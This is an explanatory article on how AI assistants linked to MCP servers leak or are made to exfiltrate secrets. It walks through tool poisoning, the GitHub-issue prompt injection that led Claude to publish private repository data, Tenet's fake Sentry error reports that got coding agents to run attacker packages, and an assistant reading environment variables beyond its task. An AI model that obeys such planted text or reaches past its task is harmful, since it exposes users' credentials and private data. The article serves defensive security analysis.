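# Data Theft and Leakage Through AI Assistants Connected to Local MCP Servers

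## What is an MCP server, and what can an assistant reach through it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, to let a chatbot search a database or read a calendar, a developer had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. Now the developer can write one small program, called an MCP server, that any application following the standard can use.

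An assistant is an application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, together with the language model behind it. MCP servers let the assistant read files, run commands and act in online accounts. Many of these servers run on the user's own computer, where source code, passwords and unpublished work are also stored. Data can leak by accident, for instance when the assistant copies a password into a web search. Attackers can also steal it, which security researchers call exfiltration. In both cases, the data often travels in the same messages that carry ordinary work.

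### One request, step by step

An MCP setup has three parts, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the host, the client and the server. The host is the application, which runs the conversation, passes text to the model and enforces permissions. A client is a component inside the application that manages the connection to one server, so an application with five servers has five clients. The server offers the tools. The model is not one of these parts and never contacts a server directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the host as the gatekeeper between the model and the servers.

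Suppose a user wants to know the weather in New York and has installed a weather server like the one in the worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns one tool with a name, a schema and a tool description. The schema formally defines the arguments the tool accepts, here a piece of text called "location". The tool description is a plain-English explanation, for the model, of what the tool is for. The application combines the tools from every connected server into one list and adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to generate its next words. The context also includes the application's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any files the assistant has opened.

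The application adds the user's question to the context. The model picks the weather tool and produces a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its argument, in this case "New York". The application may then show an approval prompt asking the user whether to go ahead. If the user agrees, the client sends the call, and the server looks up the weather and returns a line of text, "72°F, partly cloudy". The application adds that line to the context, and the model uses it to write its answer.

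In older guides, the client and server begin with a handshake to agree on a protocol version. The July 2026 revision removes the handshake and includes the version in every request, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The order of steps for using tools has not changed.

A tool's description enters the model's context before the user has approved anything, because the approval prompt covers only tool calls. A server's author can therefore give the model text as soon as the application lists the server's tools. This allows tool poisoning, the practice of hiding instructions in a tool description.

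The arguments can carry data out of the conversation. One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers. The weather example follows this principle, since the server receives only "New York". But the model had the entire context available when it wrote that argument. If the assistant had opened a file of passwords earlier in the conversation, the model could have put one of them in the location field, which accepts any text. The model can therefore send anything it has read through one connection to another server, even though the protocol keeps the connections separate.

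The remaining safeguard is the approval prompt. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require ("MUST") that a human be able to refuse tool calls, and it prescribes no design for the prompt. It also recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Claude Desktop asks before every file operation, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' setup guide, but other applications are free to ask less often. Gaire and colleagues consider this prompt the main line of defence against a misdirected assistant, and often the only one.

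The approval prompt has limits even when the user reads it. A server can label its own tools, for example as "read-only", but the application must treat these labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server, so a label alone is no reason to skip the prompt. The prompt also covers only the tool call. Once the user has let the assistant read a file, the standard does not provide for another prompt before the file's contents enter the context.

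### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server runs on the user's own computer. The application launches it as a subprocess, a program it controls, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, the text channels that every program has. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls this arrangement stdio. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and the client reaches it over HTTP. The Model Context Protocol overview gives the example of Sentry, an error-tracking company that runs its server on its own platform, where many users' clients connect to it.

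A configuration file lists the local servers that the application should start. In Claude Desktop, this is a short text file, and each entry gives a server's name, the command that starts it and any settings the command needs. The Model Context Protocol guide gives an example entry for a filesystem server, whose tools read, create, move, rename and search files. The entry lists two folders, Desktop and Downloads. Its start command also downloads the server's package and installs it without asking for confirmation, so saving the file and restarting the application is enough to put new code on the machine.

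The configuration file often also holds credentials: passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever has them access to a system. For instance, a server for a paid search service needs the user's key to that service. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, observed that popular setup guides often recommend pasting these keys directly into the file.

The two folders in the example are a boundary for the assistant, because the filesystem server's tools are meant to work only inside them, but for the server program they are just settings. The guide warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. *Connect to local MCP servers*, on the unofficial documentation site modelcontextprotocol.info, calls a list of allowed folders "an implementation agreement, not an operating-system sandbox".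 A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.

An MCP server can usually reach much more than the assistant can reach through it. For example, a weather server may offer the assistant only one harmless tool, but on most machines the program behind that tool can open the user's documents and keys and send them anywhere, with no tool call and hence no approval prompt. Some operating systems add checks (macOS prompts the user before an application first opens the Documents folder), but these protect a few places and leave the rest of the account open.

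Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends but does not require that applications start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. Red Hat, the Linux company, gives similar advice. *Security Best Practices* does require an application that offers one-click installation of local servers to first show the user the complete start command and obtain consent.

A remote server gets the arguments the model fills in and whatever the user's account on that service contains. It does not have the access to the user's disk that a local server has.

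"Local" describes only where the server runs, and the data it reads can still leave the machine. The model behind Claude Desktop, Cursor or OpenAI's Codex normally runs in a provider's data centre. When a local filesystem server reads a spreadsheet for the assistant, it passes the text to the application, which sends it over the internet to the provider as part of the model's context. A user can avoid sending the text to a provider by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, on the same machine. Even then, a local server may itself call an outside service, as a local search server does when it sends each query to the search company.

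### What the machine holds

A weather server on an empty laptop would be of little interest to anyone. The machines of developers and researchers are a different matter:

| What is there | Where it tends to sit | What it gives to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Project folders | Unreleased work, and a chance to look for flaws in it |
| SSH keys (files that log a user in to other computers) | A hidden folder in the home directory | Entry to servers and code repositories under the user's name |
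| Cloud keys | Settings files of the cloud company's tools | Stored data, and computing time on the owner's bill |
| Model-provider keys | Environment files, MCP configuration files | Use of paid AI models at the owner's expense |
| Access to a computing cluster | Login files and saved tokens | A research group's shared storage and jobs |
| Unpublished results | Notebooks, drafts, tables | Findings before their authors release them |
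| Participants' data | Spreadsheets, recordings, interview transcripts | Private facts about people who agreed to a study, not to publication |

The best count of credentials on real machines comes from an attack that did not depend on MCP. In November 2025 attackers planted malware, known as Shai-Hulud 2, in packages on npm, the public library from which JavaScript developers install code. On installation the malware searched the machine for credentials and sent them to GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitGuardian took the resulting data for 6,943 machines and ran its own detector over it. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 44% of the machines held more than 10 secrets and 5% held more than 100. (The text of the full report has "~30%" for the first figure. The published chart puts 3,074 of the 6,943 machines above ten, which is 44%.)

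GitGuardian classed 59% of the machines as build servers, which compile and test code automatically, and the 44% covers both these and developer machines. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* puts the share of developer machines even lower, at 23% of infections. Wiz, also a security vendor, worked from about 24,000 system-information files that the malware had uploaded, roughly half of them unique, and guessed each machine's type from its settings. By either count, most of the evidence comes from build servers, so the 44% is not a reliable estimate for a typical researcher's laptop.

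The number of secrets also overstates the number of separate keys. GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences but only 33,185 unique secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked when the company checked. The chart's bars add up to more than 125,000 secrets, well above the unique total, so they must include repeats, either copies on one machine or the same key on several. Each working secret turned up in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, editor settings and tool caches, so a user who deletes one copy may well leave about seven others.

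GitGuardian considers its totals conservative, because the malware did not reach the folders where AI assistants keep their memory or the caches of code editors. That may be right, though the firm has a commercial interest because it sells protection for these machines. The sample is also biased, since it contains only machines that installed an infected JavaScript package. A scanner that looks for credentials also does not detect interview transcripts or unpublished results.

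GitGuardian (2026) analyzed a related strain of malware from August 2026 and found that it carried a list of 469 locations to search across Linux, Windows and macOS, up from 189 in an earlier version. The additions include the configuration files of Cursor, Codex and several other AI assistants.

### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

Malware has to run on a machine before it can search it, but an assistant with file access is already running there, and an outsider can sometimes steer it with text alone. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, an email, a bug report or the result of a tool call, as if they came from the user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains instructions for any AI reading it to do something else.

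In conventional software, a programmer who looks up a customer's name in a database can send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model instead receives everything in its context as one sequence of text. The application marks which passages come from the user and which from a tool, but the marks are part of the same input. The model has learned in training to give them weight, but no mechanism forces it to. Further training can make mistakes rarer but cannot rule them out.

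A developer also couldn't fix this by having the model ignore every instruction outside the user's messages, because some tasks require following those instructions. People ask assistants to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation, or to deal with the requests in their inbox. Whether an instruction is part of the task or an intrusion depends on what the user meant, which the model has to infer.

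MCP adds more text of uncertain origin to what the model reads. Gaire and colleagues write that many implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, singles out the tool description, which the model takes in as trusted context although the server's author wrote it. MCP also increases the harm an injection can do. An injection into a chatbot without tools mostly produces bad text, while an assistant with a file tool and a web tool can fetch a key and send it off. This does not strictly require an attacker, as Red Hat points out that a model may choose an action the user never intended even when no one has acted maliciously.

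### Who can receive the data

The model provider receives whatever enters the context, and its terms govern how long it keeps the text and whether it trains on it. A connected service, such as a search engine or an issue tracker, receives the arguments of each call sent to it. The user chose to deal with both, but may not have meant to share a given file with them.

Users often know a server's author only as a name on a package. If the server is remote, its operator sees the arguments passed to it. If it is local, its code can read much of the user's account and send data back to the author. Private data can also reach the public when an assistant posts it to an open repository, or when a user uploads a project that still contains the configuration file and its keys.

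An attacker may be the server's author or an outsider who has no server. An outsider who can get a prompt injection into the model's input can try to make the assistant send data to an address the outsider controls, or post it on a public page where the outsider can collect it.

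## What leaves the machine when nobody is attacking?

An assistant sends data to outside companies throughout the working day. Users agree to most of this sharing when they open an account, but some of it breaks promises they have made to others, such as an employer or study participants. Some secrets also end up on public websites, usually because the assistant or its user wrote a key into a file that somebody later published.

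### What the provider receives

Suppose a researcher keeps survey answers in a spreadsheet and asks the assistant for the participants' average age. If the assistant opens the file with the filesystem server's read tool, the provider receives every row the tool returns, including names and comments irrelevant to the question, even though the researcher sees only the average.

The provider will usually receive those rows more than once, because the model keeps nothing between requests and the application resends the conversation with each one. Text from a file that the assistant opened in the morning can still be sent in the afternoon, until the user starts a new conversation or the application trims the old one.

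The assistant could instead write a short program that computes the average on the laptop, and read only the result. The provider then gets the program and one number. This protects the participants' privacy much better, but the model often first reads a few rows to learn what the columns contain, and those rows describe real people. The answer looks the same either way, so users have to check the tool calls to see what the assistant read.

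Credentials leave the machine the same way. *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, describes users who paste a failing request into the chat, including the key, to ask what is wrong with it. An assistant can also find keys while searching a project. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the leaks in its data began outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira, both of which have MCP servers.

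Some applications send more than the model needs. Sonar relays a report that a security researcher recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found it uploading developers' entire git repositories (project folders with their full history of changes) to a cloud storage bucket. The researcher had planted a fake key and a database password in a settings file, and both appeared unredacted in the traffic. One observation of one product is weak evidence about other assistants, but it shows that users can't rely on the chat window to know what an application sends.

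A case from NordLayer, a network-security company, shows how loosely people use the word "leak" here. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report on the news site TechRadar, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant then read all the computer's environment variables, the settings that the system hands to programs, which often include passwords. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. The exposed material included live production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

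The published summary of the case identifies no outsider who obtained the passwords. Whatever the assistant read went into its context, so the likely recipient is the model's provider. The company would still have had good reason to change the passwords. The headline says the assistant "confessed", but this is weak evidence because a model asked whether it has leaked something will produce a plausible answer. A log of its tool calls would be a better record. NordLayer also has a commercial interest, since it sells a tool that, according to Foroudian (2026) in *AI Scout*, checks prompts and uploads for credentials before they leave the company.

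### What the provider may keep and train on

The answer depends mainly on the type of account. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) whether it could train models on their chats and coding sessions. Business customers have separate terms. Any Cursor user can switch on Privacy Mode, which was on by default for business teams. The table shows the terms and defaults in late 2025. Both companies have changed their terms before, so anyone with sensitive files should check the current terms and their own account settings.

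| Account and setting | May the company train on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer plan, training allowed | Yes | Up to five years |
| Anthropic consumer plan, training refused | No | 30 days |
| Anthropic business account | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days as standard, or not at all under a special agreement |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Yes | Cursor may store prompts and code |
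| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | No | Model providers keep nothing; Cursor may store some code to run certain features |

The 30-day period has exceptions. Chats stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, and Anthropic keeps text for longer when its systems flag it for misuse. The terms also depend on the account, so a developer who uses a personal Pro plan for work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, comes under the consumer terms, whatever the employer has negotiated.

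Cursor's users normally send data to at least two companies. In 2025 every request passed through Cursor's own servers before reaching the model's provider, even when the user supplied their own key for that provider. Cursor also indexed projects so that the assistant could search them by meaning. It uploaded the code in small pieces and computed an embedding of each piece, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then discarded the code and kept the embeddings, along with some information about the files. It did this even with Privacy Mode on. Embeddings can't be read as text, but researchers have reconstructed text from them in some cases.

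Foma (2026), summarising Cursor's own account on the blog bokonon.ai, writes that in November 2026 an attacker used an exposed access key to copy a store of coding sessions. Cursor shared the store with Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. The sessions dated mostly from 2025 and came from users without Privacy Mode, so Cursor's terms allowed it to train on them. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed, affecting less than 0.01% of customers, and the attacker used these credentials to reach internal systems.

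Those users were exposed because the text of their sessions still existed a year later, in a place that two companies could reach. Nothing had gone wrong during the sessions, and Cursor was entitled to keep them. For someone choosing settings, the retention period therefore deserves as much attention as whether the data is used for training, which gets most of the publicity.

### When an ordinary transfer breaks an agreement

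A transfer to a provider is authorised if the user has accepted the provider's terms and has the right to share the data. People usually have that right over their own notes and code, but often not over an employer's source code, a dataset received under a data agreement, or material from research participants.

A researcher's ethics approval may say that only the project team will see the interview transcripts and that the transcripts will stay on the university's storage. If she asks Claude Desktop to summarise a folder of them, Anthropic receives the transcripts, and she has broken those conditions even if nobody at Anthropic reads them. Switching off training doesn't help, because the approval limited who could receive the transcripts. Deleting names may not help either, since an interview can identify a person by job, town and family.

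The same request could be proper at another university. The researcher may send the transcripts if the university has a suitable contract with the provider and both the approval and the consent form allow outside processing. Data-protection law often requires such a contract. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires an organisation that has another company process personal data on its behalf to have a contract governing what the company does with the data. Such contracts commonly come with business accounts but generally not with personal ones.

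Agreements for shared datasets tend to name who may use the data and where they may store it. An assistant can break such an agreement even when nobody has asked about the dataset, by opening a dataset file in the folder where it is working to see whether the file is relevant.

### Keys in MCP configuration files

Providers are at least companies with terms and contracts, but anyone can read a public GitHub repository, including people who run programs that search it for keys.

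MCP configuration files can easily end up on GitHub. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores settings for a user's own servers in a file in the home directory, and settings for a project's servers in a separate file in the project folder so that colleagues can share them. The project file goes to GitHub with the rest of the project, along with any key that somebody pasted into it while following a setup guide. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a key that the user has deleted from the main file can survive in a backup.

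GitGuardian searched public GitHub for its 2026 study and found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when the company tested them. Owners will have cancelled some of the rest, and some may have been dummies. Others may be of a kind that GitGuardian cannot test, since it has no automatic check for 46% of the critical secrets it finds, so 2,117 is best treated as a minimum.

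Google API keys made up the largest group of valid secrets, at 19.2%. PostgreSQL connection strings followed at 14%. Each of these contains the address of a database with the user name and password for it. The next three kinds were keys for services that search or read the web: Firecrawl (11.9%), Perplexity (11.2%) and Brave Search (11%). A stolen search key mostly costs its owner money. A connection string lets a stranger into the data, and 14% of 2,117 is nearly 300 databases. (GitGuardian's text applies the 14% to all the leaked secrets, while the chart beside it is for valid ones only.)

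These numbers show that the practice is common, but not how risky it is to keep a key in an MCP file. Estimating that risk would require knowing how many such files contain no key or never leave the machine. Keys exposed this way may also keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets, found in all kinds of files, that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

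### Do AI-assisted commits leak more?

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. When Claude Code makes one, it normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author, so outsiders can count these commits. GitGuardian reports that they leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub.

GitGuardian's chart counts secrets per 1,000 commits, so the 3.2% figure means 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, not that 3.2% of commits contain a secret. The baseline fits this reading, since GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion commits, or 14.8 per 1,000. A commit with ten keys counts as much as ten commits with one key each, so a modest number of commits with many secrets could account for a good part of the gap between the two rates.

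*AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, misstates the comparison group when it says that AI tools doubled the leak rate "compared to human developers". GitGuardian's baseline covers all public commits, including those that people made with Claude Code or another assistant. GitGuardian did not measure a group of commits written by humans alone.

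Even a clean comparison would leave other explanations open. People who use Claude Code may be building different things, such as programs that call several AI services and so need several keys. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% in 2025, to about 1.28 million. The users may also be less experienced, as 54% of developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. An assistant can also write far more code per commit than a person would, in which case the leak rate per line might be no higher. Separating these causes would require following the same developers before and after they started using the tool, or comparing commits of similar size in similar projects.

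Leaked secrets grew by 34% in 2025 and commits by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% in the year when AI-assisted coding took off. This doesn't suggest that developers became much less careful overall. It also doesn't rule out that AI tools increase leaks, because AI-assisted commits were a small share of the total.

GitGuardian itself warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because a developer decides what to accept and publish. That caution is fair, but GitGuardian has not shown that developers cause the gap, and the 3.2% figure does not show that Claude Code does. The doubling is a correlation worth investigating, but a buyer choosing between assistants should not put much weight on it.

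### Passwords in saved permissions

A November 2026 study gives much better evidence that a tool's design can cause leaks. It examines Claude Code's approval prompt for shell commands, which are typed instructions to run a program. An MCP server need not be involved.

Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most shell commands, and users can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first time a user chooses this, Claude Code creates a local settings file in the project folder. The file sometimes records a general pattern, such as any command that runs the project's tests, and sometimes the exact command. If that command contains a database password, the file stores the password in plain text.

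The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a company that sells software-security products, searched public GitHub for this file and found 104,185 copies. Of those, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets.

Apiiro then searched beyond the current local settings files. *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), from the Japanese technology site IT Post, gives the total as 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, so 1,160 were outside those files. Of these, 734 remained only in older versions of the file, which git keeps after the owner deletes it. The other 426 came from places such as saved conversations with the assistant and the shared settings file that teams publish on purpose. That shared file contained secrets in 298 of 76,011 copies, or 0.4%.

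The secrets included 379 database passwords, 122 keys that give wide access to databases at the hosting company Supabase, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. According to The Hacker News, one of the most serious was the owner's password for a database of medical records. Half of the affected repositories had exposed their file for at least 217 days.

Apiiro did not test any of the secrets, so the number of working keys could be well below 2,539. It counted a value if it matched the known format of a company's keys, or if it was a password next to the address of a public server, and an AI reviewer had to agree in either case. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. The study does not show how many strangers had found the secrets.

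Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and concluded that the application causes it, regardless of the model. It also compared 16 coding agents. According to IT Post, Claude Code was the only one that Apiiro confirmed writes complete approved commands into a project file by default.

To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to that computer's list of files for git to ignore when it first writes the file inside a git repository. The list stays on the computer, so it has no effect on a colleague's copy of the project. This safeguard also fails if the file is already in the repository, or if the folder became a repository only after the file was written.

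Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a reply by Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, in an online discussion. He acknowledged that Claude Code had never removed secrets from these files and said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He also argued that people must have created and published these copies by hand, since Claude Code tells git to ignore the file.

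That last claim is doubtful. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers that Claude Code often publishes the file itself. The count does not quite prove this, because once a person has added a file to a repository, anyone's later commits can include changes to it. But if a folder becomes a repository after Claude Code has written the file there, the file can easily be published without anyone having created anything by hand.

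Cherny recommended auto mode and secret scanning. In auto mode, now the default, users no longer keep a list of approved commands. A reader pointed out that the same thing can happen if auto mode asks about a sensitive command, and Cherny answered "good catch". GitHub and similar sites offer secret scanning. Apiiro had run two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215. Scanners are good at recognising the fixed format of a company's keys, but they can miss a password that somebody chose because it looks like any other word in a command.

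Users had reported the problem long before. According to Slashdot, an automated program closed an August 2025 bug report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. Users filed three more, and Anthropic answered none of the reports, according to Apiiro. By 8 November 2026 Anthropic had given no date for a fix.

### Other files that carry secrets out

The same settings file also ends up on npm. Lakera, another security vendor, checked about 46,500 newly uploaded packages there. TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that 428 of them contained the file and that 33 of those files, about one in 13, held live credentials. That share is far higher than Apiiro's 1.1%, but it is based on 33 files, and the two companies counted differently. Claude Code's precaution does not cover npm uploads, because npm does not use git's computer-wide ignore list.

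Another source of leaks is instruction files, which are notes in a project folder on how an assistant should work on that project. Developers sometimes put a key in them for the assistant to use. *The New .env*, a study by the network-security company Radware, found Google keys most often. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so the developers had apparently kept it out of the files they expected people to read.

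Assistants also write logs, which few users open. Foma describes a fault in Hermes, an open-source agent. When a request to the model failed, Hermes saved the whole request, including the key that authorised it, for later diagnosis. Its export function left out the files known to hold secrets but included these records, so anyone who shared an exported profile also shared the key. Foma found seven such records on one machine, each with a live key. Foma's explanation applies to all of these cases. An assistant that works with credentials reads them, and any file that records what it read may contain them.

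Scanners that look for keys in text will miss pictures. Developers often ask a coding agent to attach screenshots when it submits their changes for review. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that agents had published more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages in this way, from developers at over 300 organisations. Many showed unreleased products. Glow, which made the count, sells security software for developers' machines. A research group that asks an agent to document its progress could publish a chart of unreleased results in the same way.

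## How can a stranger's text make the assistant send data out?

Nobody was trying to steal the data in those leaks. An outsider who wants a particular file or key may be able to use prompt injection to make the assistant fetch it and send it out. They only need to put text where the assistant will read it.

An attacker can put instructions for the assistant in a tool description, but then has to persuade the user to install a server. It is often easier to use a server the user already has. A GitHub server returns bug reports, a mail server returns emails, and a help-desk server returns customers' complaints. Strangers write much of this material, and a server working as intended passes it to the assistant unchanged.

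### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes such an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant read and change the projects in a user's GitHub account. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, set up an account with a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private ones containing personal projects and details about their owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

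Playing the attacker, they filed an issue (a bug report or suggestion) on the Pacman game. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its opening in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The issue praised the project and regretted that the author was not better known. To fix that, it suggested reading the introductory file of every repository the author owns, then adding a chapter about the author to the game's introductory file. A person going through the issues would probably have found it odd but friendly.

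Then they played the user and asked Claude to look at the open issues.

| What happened | Why nothing stopped it |
|---|---|
| A stranger filed an issue on the public repository | GitHub lets anyone with an account do this |
| The assistant listed the issues and read them | The user had asked it to |
| The assistant read files in the private repositories | The server acts for the user's account, which can open them |
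| The assistant wrote what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository | The same account can propose changes there |
| The pull request appeared on the web | Everything in a public repository does |

The pull request gave the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The attacker needed no password and no programming error. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server can reach private information because it works through the user's account. GitHub confirmed that the account could open each repository, but nobody checked whether the user wanted a private one opened to review a game's issues, and GitHub had no way to tell.

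Invariant Labs calls its finding a "critical vulnerability" in the GitHub server, but also writes, more accurately, that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching it. Any assistant connected to the same server with the same access could receive the same GitHub issue, so updating the server doesn't protect users.

The approval prompt could have stopped the attack. Claude Desktop asks by default before each tool call, and a request to read a private repository should look strange to someone who only wanted to see bug reports. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gives no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as the researchers' suspicion. A user who had allowed the read could still have stopped the attack at the pull request, but only by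 reading the proposed text closely enough to notice a salary in it.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible with one model and an account made for the purpose, but it includes no success rate. Invariant Labs also writes, without giving test results, that many ready-made prompt injection detectors miss this attack. It recommends its own scanner and rule-enforcing software instead.

According to GitHub (2025), its server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials, so that an injected instruction cannot as easily make an assistant paste a key into a public page. The scan would not have protected the owner of the Pacman game, because a salary and a plan to emigrate have no fixed format for a scanner to recognise.

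A real case of this kind may have occurred. The news site Forkast's summary of the Black Hat security conference describes a 2026 talk by the games company Roblox on how it confines its coding assistants. The summary mentions an earlier incident in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to upload production credentials to a public repository. It doesn't give a date, name the victim or say what happened to the credentials, which is too little detail to treat the incident as established.

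### Planted error reports

Claude only moved text in the GitHub demonstration. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack in which the assistant runs a program the attacker chose. The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls this "agentjacking".

The attack uses Sentry, the error-tracking service. When a website crashes in a visitor's browser, code on the page reports the error to Sentry using a key, called a DSN, that the page must contain. The key lets its holder submit errors but not read any, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Anyone who opens the page's source code can copy the key and report an error that never happened.

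Tenet's fake errors contained a section headed "Resolution", with a command to run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, formatting marks in the text made it look just like Sentry's own guidance when Sentry's MCP server returned the error. When a developer asked the assistant to fix unresolved errors, it fetched them, treated the command as the official fix, and ran it. The command downloaded a package from npm and started it.

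Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor can already run programs on the laptop through the command line, and the Sentry connection supplied only the text. Once the package is running, it can read keys and send them out with no further tool call for anyone to approve.

Tenet reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that it worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. It also reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran Tenet's test package before the trial ended on 17 June. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* also lists hosting providers, scientific software firms, startups and individual developers. Tenet thus tested the attack on working developers as well as on its own machines,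 which is rare in this field and makes the result more persuasive than a laboratory demonstration.

Tenet reports a success rate of 85%, counting an attempt as a success if the assistant ran the package, whether or not anyone lost data. Infosecurity Magazine, The Next Web's *Agentjacking* and Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, all give the rate without the number of attempts.

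The rate also depends on what Tenet counted as an attempt. If it counted only cases where an assistant read a planted error, 85% measures how often the assistants then followed the planted instructions. The share of all planted errors that caused a package to run would be lower, since many developers never ask an assistant about their errors. The 85% is good evidence that the attack often works, but a team can't reliably estimate its own risk from it without knowing what Tenet counted.

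Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations. It searched for Sentry keys that accept events, for instance in the code of websites and with Censys, a search engine for systems connected to the internet. Tenet counted an organisation if it found such a key, whether or not anyone there had connected an assistant to Sentry and whether or not the assistant would run a stranger's command. Hyrax opens its post by reporting 85% exploitation "across 2,388 exposed orgs", which combines two unrelated numbers. Further down, the post correctly ties the 85% to the tests at more than 100 organisations. As an estimate of how many organisations an attacker could send errors to, 2,388 is surely too low, because every site that reports browser errors to Sentry publishes such a key by design.

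Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the problem, called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string in the test messages. An attacker can get around such a filter by changing the wording. VPNCentral adds that Sentry left the wider problem to the companies that make the models.

Sentry has a point about the keys. A service that collects errors from strangers' browsers has to accept text from strangers, and they could just as easily copy any secret hidden in the page to authenticate them. But Sentry also decides how its MCP server presents an error to a model. It could mark which text a visitor may have written and which text Sentry wrote, and remove formatting that makes the visitor's text look like Sentry's. Models would still sometimes follow the planted text, but their input would at least show that it may have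 come from a visitor.

Tenet reports that assistants ran the package even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Perhaps they did not treat the data as untrusted because it came from a service the developer had chosen and looked like that service's own advice.

A prompt that shows the command gives the developer a chance to refuse it, and a network rule that blocks unknown addresses can stop the package from sending out what it collects. Tenet's claim that "nothing catches it" therefore goes too far, though each action does look normal to antivirus software or a firewall. An approved assistant queries an approved service and installs a package, as developers do all day. Tenet argues that the only place left to stop the attack is the agent while it runs, which is where its own product works.

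SC Media reports that at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Tenet's researchers showed a version of the Sentry attack that also works through Cloudflare, which shields websites from hostile traffic, and Datadog, which collects logs. For Cloudflare, the attacker sends the website a request that the firewall is sure to block, and puts the instructions in the line where a browser normally identifies itself. Cloudflare blocks the request but records that line, and the assistant reads the instructions in the record.

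### Did real attackers use it on Nutrient?

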